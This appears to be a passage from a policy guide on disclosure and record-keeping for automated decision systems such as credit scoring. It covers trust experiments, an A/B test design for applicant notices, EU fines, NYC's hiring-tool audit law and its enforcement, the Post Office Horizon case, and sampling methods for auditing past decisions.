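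People judge much better whether to trust an AI assistant when they learn the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time.

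The refused applicant is like the people without feedback, because she sees one decision and may never learn whether it was right. The operator can't give her a series of test cases, but a letter naming the records behind her score gives her something to check, much like the links in the table.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 news readers in which a detailed account of AI use lowered trust and subscriptions, but a one-line notice did not. Both types of notice made readers check sources more. The sample is too small to settle how long a notice should be, but the extra checking may be worth more than the lost trust.

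### Data sources, audits and logs

In nearly all these experiments, researchers tell participants that AI was used or explain its output to them. Few have tested the other kinds of disclosure that the law requires.

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested disclosure about training data. They showed 430 people a prototype classification system and varied the quality of the labels on its training data. High-quality labelling made the data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system, but not when the system showed bias. According to Penn State, people who noticed bias trusted the system less but still wanted to use it as much, so stated trust and intended behaviour again differed.

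Participants could compare the information about the data with what they saw the system do. But a credit applicant sees only her own result, so a reassuring summary of the training data could win her trust even if the model treats people like her unfairly.

*Beyond Black Boxes* reports three studies in which a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in the system and their intention to use it. But for that trust to be well calibrated, the label must appear only on systems that deserve it. If people can't tell a strict audit from a superficial one, a label based on either could have the same effect.

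Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on logs. The operator could tell half its applicants that it keeps a record of each decision for 12 months, and see whether more of them ask for the record than in the other half. Any effect on regulators' trust would be harder to measure, because there are too few regulators for an experiment.

### Comparing two notices

A larger version of the operator's quick notice test would be better evidence about its applicants than research on adverts or dismissal letters. Many of the disclosure experiments also used only US, Dutch or UK participants, as *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) points out. The procedure has five steps:

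1. Write two lawful notices. Notice A gives everything the GDPR requires in formal wording. Notice B gives the same information in plain language, names Norvane and explains how to correct a mistake.
2. Randomly assign each person who opens the application page to one notice, until 2,000 people have seen each. Showing A one week and B the next would mix up the effect of the notice with that of a new phone or a holiday.
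3. Choose the main outcome before looking at any results. With four independent outcomes and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.
4. Count everyone who saw a notice, including people who left without applying. If notice B puts some people off, the refused applicants in the two groups are no longer comparable.
5. Have employees who don't know which notice an applicant saw decide whether a challenge is correct.

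For each outcome, the operator can calculate the smallest difference it would reliably detect:

difference = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates with notices A and B, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

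To measure understanding, the operator can use the same follow-up questions as in the quick test. Suppose 800 in each group reply, and half of those who saw notice A answer correctly. If 57% of the notice B group do, the formula gives 2.8 × √[(0.250 + 0.245) / 800] = 0.07. The test can therefore detect a difference of 7 percentage points. With plausible starting rates for the other outcomes, the results are:

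| Outcome | People counted in each group | Rate with notice A (assumed) | Smallest increase the test would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 800 | 50% | To 57% |
| Withdrawals before applying | 2,000 | 10% (200 people) | To 12.8% (256 people) |
| Complaints | 2,000 | 1% (20 people) | To 2.1% (42 people) |
| Correct challenges | 2,000 | 0.2% (4 people) | To about 0.8% (17 people) |

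The operator shouldn't treat every withdrawal or complaint as a failure. A customer who reads in the notice that prepaid plans need no credit check and then buys one has used the notice well, so the operator should count those purchases separately. More complaints may mean only that more people know how to complain. If well-founded challenges rise while unfounded ones don't, people are directing their distrust at faulty decisions, which is the closest this test comes to measuring calibrated trust.

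Unfortunately, 2,000 people are too few to reliably detect a realistic rise in correct challenges. If 1,800 people in each group apply and the operator refuses a fifth of them, it makes 360 refusals per group. If 5% of those are based on a mistake, only 18 people could correctly challenge their refusal, and the test would reliably detect an improvement only if at least 17 of them did. To detect a more realistic rise, from 0.2% to 0.3% of each group, the operator would need about 39,000 people in each group, or roughly four months of applications.

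The operator could therefore use the smaller test to choose the notice that people understand better, and keep counting challenges for longer. It could also add a question about stated trust with almost no extra effort. With 800 replies in each group, the test would detect a difference of d = 0.14, about the same as the effect of Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings. But if notice B scored higher on trust and no better on understanding, the operator would have no good reason to prefer it.

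## Checking that the records and notices are real

Notice B could do best in that test and still be untrue. An applicant may fully understand the notice's statements that no employee will look at her application and that the operator deletes refused applications after 12 months, but she can't check either one. Someone with access has to compare the notice with the records, and the records with what the systems did.

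### Who can check, and what they can see

| Checker | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's internal audit team | Everything the operator holds | Sees only what the contract allows at the supplier, and works for the company it checks |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the client provides | The client usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Data protection authority | Personal data, records, premises and equipment | Can inspect only a few of the companies it supervises |
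| Market surveillance authority | Technical documentation, training and test data, logs and sometimes source code | The duties for credit scoring start only in December 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Documentation of general-purpose models, and the models themselves | Doesn't supervise an ordinary credit model |
| Court | Any relevant evidence that it orders a party to produce | Acts only when somebody brings a case |

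Some checks need little access. A data protection inspector who doubts the 12-month limit in the notice can ask for the oldest refused application in the operator's database. If it is 31 months old and there was no complaint, the notice is false. An internal auditor could do the same check in an afternoon and immediately tell the staff responsible, which is what made the difference in the hospital trial.

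Market surveillance authorities will have the widest access to Norvane's scoring system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have already tried checks based on the data and documentation.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and fine the provider for breaches such as a missing training data summary.

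A court can order a company to hand over documents that no regulator has asked for. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, if a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The rules cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so the refused applicant couldn't use them to challenge her score.

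### What missing or false records can cost

Under both EU laws, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The last column gives the maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

| Failure | Law | Maximum | With a turnover of €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of processing activities | GDPR | €10 million or 2% | €20 million |
| No proper privacy notice, or no proper reply to an access request | GDPR | €20 million or 4% | €40 million |
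| No logs or technical documentation for a high-risk system, or no notice that a chatbot is AI | AI Act | €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| No training data summary for a general-purpose model | AI Act | €15 million or 3% | €30 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request | AI Act | €7.5 million or 1% | €10 million |

For most breaches of the AI Act, smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher.

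The last row is surprisingly low. Suppose a supplier has no logs and expects the full €30 million fine if it admits this. If it invents some logs and the authority finds out, it might pay €40 million for the two breaches together. Inventing the logs therefore carries a lower expected fine if the chance of discovery is below 75%. Criminal law and the loss of customers make it less attractive, and few companies would receive the maximum fine. But an authority still needs evidence that can expose a false log, such as an invoice that gives the true number of scores or a Merkle root that the supplier sent to an outsider at the time.

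Three cases from 2025 turned wholly or partly on records that were missing or wrong.

The clearest case is TikTok's. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company €530 million over access by staff in China to European users' data. Most of the fine, €485 million, was for these data transfers. The GDPR put the burden of proof on TikTok, which had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The other €45 million was for a privacy policy that didn't name China. During the inquiry TikTok had told the Commission that it didn't store European users' data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted finding some there. The Commission opened a second inquiry into this. TikTok appealed against the fine.

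In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its credit models for discriminatory effects and had sent rejected applicants notices with inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing, and because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the notices were accurate.

The third case concerned a fatal crash in Florida in 2019 involving a Tesla on Autopilot. The victims' lawyers asked for the data the car had recorded, and Tesla said it couldn't find it. An expert working for the victims then recovered data from the car's computer indicating that the car had sent the recording to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding anything. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can establish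 how much the missing recording influenced the verdict.

In all three cases, somebody already had a reason to investigate. A law that depends on public records also has to work when nobody has complained. New York City has provided the best-documented test of such a law.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score or sort people who apply for a job or promotion. The city adopted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out what an employer must do before it uses such a tool:

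- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either.
- **Publish.** The employer must post a summary of the audit and the date on which it began using the tool. The summary gives the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.
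- **Notify.** Candidates who live in the city must hear at least ten business days in advance that the employer will use the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses.

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by ethnicity and for combinations of the two.

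Under the four-fifths rule, US authorities have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met its duties under this law, although it may be breaking others.

A breach costs between $500 and $1,500 a day. Job applicants can't sue under the law, so its effect depends on the city's enforcement and on applicants who read the audits and avoid employers with bad results.

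### Why silence proved nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether an applicant could find this information. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers excluded other kinds of documents, 18 employers had an audit report, 13 had a notice, and 11 had both.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be waiting for an auditor, may have kept its audit private, or may have posted it on a page that nobody can find. It may also send its notices by email. Some of these are breaches and some aren't, but outsiders can't tell which applies. The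 researchers call this "null compliance".

The last explanation is the most important, because the city's rules leave so much to the employer. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose the phone operator and a rival both buy the same CV tool for their New York shops. The operator's managers give the tool's ranking more weight than anything else, while the rival's give the ranking and the interview equal weight. Only the operator needs an audit, and an applicant can't see the difference. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

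The study is limited because most of the employers it checked were ones that hire Cornell University graduates, the search took place within months of the start of enforcement, and the students couldn't see notices that arrive only after someone applies. The central problem, which more time wouldn't have solved, is that nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A single breach costs at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365), while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a claimant in a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors in a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in Wright and colleagues' sample had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began.

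The AI Act leaves less room for this, because the operator's CV tool is high-risk however much weight the managers give it, and even a provider that claims an exemption must register. A missing entry in the EU database will therefore be stronger evidence of non-compliance than a missing audit is in New York. However, the database won't show which private employers use the tool.

### What the published audits contained

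Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit.

In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, though the law requires it. In 83%, sex or ethnicity was missing for some applicants, and in several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those without.

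Missing data can greatly change the impact ratio. Suppose the example above also had 100 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 200 and the impact ratio 0.4. If they were all women and all advanced, the rate would be 140 out of 200 and the ratio 1.4. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. When Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the extreme case is unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others in sex and ethnicity.

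The data behind the ratios varied just as much. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, which auditors may pool from several employers. A reader often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16% used test data, for which the city sets no standards. In one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit has the required tables but contains no information about how the tool treats anyone.

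At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, whereas Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. Most of this gap comes from counting reports instead of ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each. If low ratios occurred at random in 2.3% of cases, the chance of at least one in a report with 30 ratios would be 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. A single low ratio among 30 is therefore weak evidence that a tool discriminates.

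Some employers or auditors also erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. They recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a version number for each tool. The version number matters most to anyone comparing two years, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or just from different applicants.

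### The same 32 companies, checked twice

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

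Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells such audits, so they would gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller called the problems potential because nobody had investigated them fully, and they may not involve 17 different companies.

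The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published lists of employers with audits, and the department took the 32 companies from those lists. The review therefore did not check employers that had published nothing.

For those, the department relied on complaints, and it received two in the whole period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing. Applicants would also have found it hard to write a complaint, because the city asks for the name and type of the tool, which they would normally learn from the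 notice they say they never received.

Six months before the audit appeared, the department's head had in effect predicted its findings. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that her department wasn't expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and hadn't received many complaints. The department replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its helpline lost most complaints and its review missed most problems, so it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been widespread.

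The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more use of the technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look systematically for unreported breaches, or to investigate all the problems the Comptroller had found. Employers that disclose nothing are therefore in the same position as before.

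### What changed in 2026

The duties haven't changed. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still lists the same three failings that people can report: no audit, no published summary and no notice. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires one study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and adds no duties for private employers. In May a council member proposed a city AI office with its own complaint portal.

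The department itself has changed more. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over in January. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. An October report in The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, describes a strategy that relies on enforcing existing laws.

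Levine may not make Local Law 144 his first priority. In *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that "the solution to vast power asymmetries is more disclosure" and argued for clear rules with vigorous enforcement, such as a minimum pay rate for delivery workers. He was talking mainly about prices and wages that companies set with personal data, but his criticism also applies to Local Law 144, which lets an employer use a biased tool as long as the employer publishes the bias.

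Connecticut's 2026 law requires detailed notices about hiring tools from October 2027 but no bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers there will avoid the cost of a weak audit, but applicants will receive no bias figures. Since an audit in New York could be based on random numbers, better data standards would have been more useful than omitting audits.

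### The Post Office and the log of known errors

In New York, many of the records either didn't exist or were never checked. The British Post Office's supplier had kept detailed records of its system's faults, but the people who needed those records couldn't get them.

From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that involved no AI. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch actually held, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch usually had to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

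Fujitsu's engineers kept a Known Error Log that described each fault, its symptoms and what support staff should do about it. In 2010 Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her defence asked for records of Horizon's faults and didn't get them. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The law made Misra's position worse, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. She needed the fault records to challenge that presumption, but without them she could hardly show that there was a fault worth investigating.

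The log came out because 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. The Post Office first questioned whether such a log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. The claimants obtained thousands of entries through the proceedings, and thousands of earlier versions emerged only after the hearings ended. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

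The Post Office was in roughly the phone operator's position, and Fujitsu was in Norvane's. Horizon also produced detailed transaction logs, but under the contract the Post Office had to pay extra for extracts beyond an annual limit, and in many prosecutions it didn't obtain them. Before any dispute arises, the operator should therefore make sure that its contract with Norvane provides a current list of known faults for each version of the model, the logs for any disputed refusal at no extra charge, and permission to show both to the applicant or a court. Under the AI Act, a provider must tell deployers when it finds that a high-risk system doesn't comply and corrects it, but it doesn't have to share every fault it knows about.

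### Rebuilding twenty decisions

The operator can test its own records without waiting for a regulator or a lawsuit. It chooses 20 past decisions and tries to rebuild each one from the records alone:

1. **Draw the sample from a list outside the log.** Norvane's invoices or the web form's own count will do. An auditor who draws from the log can never pick a refusal that the log has missed.
2. **Let a computer choose at random.** If the team that runs the system picks the files, it will pick tidy ones.
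3. **Define failure in advance.** For example, the rebuilt score must match the recorded one exactly, and the work must take no more than two hours.
4. **Give the job to someone who didn't build or run the system, and don't let her ask colleagues.** If she has to phone an engineer to find out the threshold, the records have failed.
5. **Rebuild the decision.** She runs the archived model on the archived inputs, applies the threshold in force that day, and compares the result with the letter the applicant received and the notice she saw.
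6. **Look outside the records.** She traces two of the inputs back to the company that supplied them, and checks whether Norvane knew of a fault in that version of the model.
7. **Count each failed decision once, under the first cause she meets.**

The sixth step is there because someone who rebuilt Misra's accounts from Horizon's own figures might have arrived at the same false shortfall.

The results might look like this:

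| Result | Decisions | What the operator should repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt in full | 16 | Nothing |
| No log entry | 1 | Logging when the supplier's service is down |
| Old threshold not stored | 2 | The software that changes the threshold |
| Letter gives a reason that didn't affect the score | 1 | The template for explanations |

The causes of the failures are more useful than the total number. Two failures over the threshold suggest a fault that probably affects every decision from the same period, and the operator can confirm this by checking a few more of those decisions. The total is a poor guide to the overall failure rate, because 4 failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

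A clean result is also easy to overrate. If a share *p* of all decisions can't be rebuilt, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them is

(1 − *p*)²⁰

| True failure rate | Chance of finding no failures in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 13.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% |

By the usual 95% standard, the operator can rule out only failure rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Zero failures in 20 therefore rule out rates above about 14%. If the operator refuses 4,000 people a month and samples only refusals, up to about 560 a month might still have unusable records. The sample is good evidence against a general breakdown, such as a threshold that the software never stores, but weak evidence against a fault that affects one refusal in fifty.

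The operator needs to check 59 decisions without finding a failure to rule out a failure rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. It can build up the sample over time. If it checks 20 decisions a month for a year and none of the 240 fails, the average failure rate over the year was probably below about 1.2%. The operator should also check some cases that a random sample will rarely include, such as decisions made during an outage or changed by a reviewer, and count them separately because they would distort the estimate for ordinary decisions.

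This arithmetic assumes that the checker notices every failure. If she notices only half, finding no failures in a sample of 20 rules out only failure rates above about 28%. The department in New York found one problem in files where the Comptroller's staff found 17. The operator should therefore have a second person rebuild five of the same decisions without seeing the first person's results.
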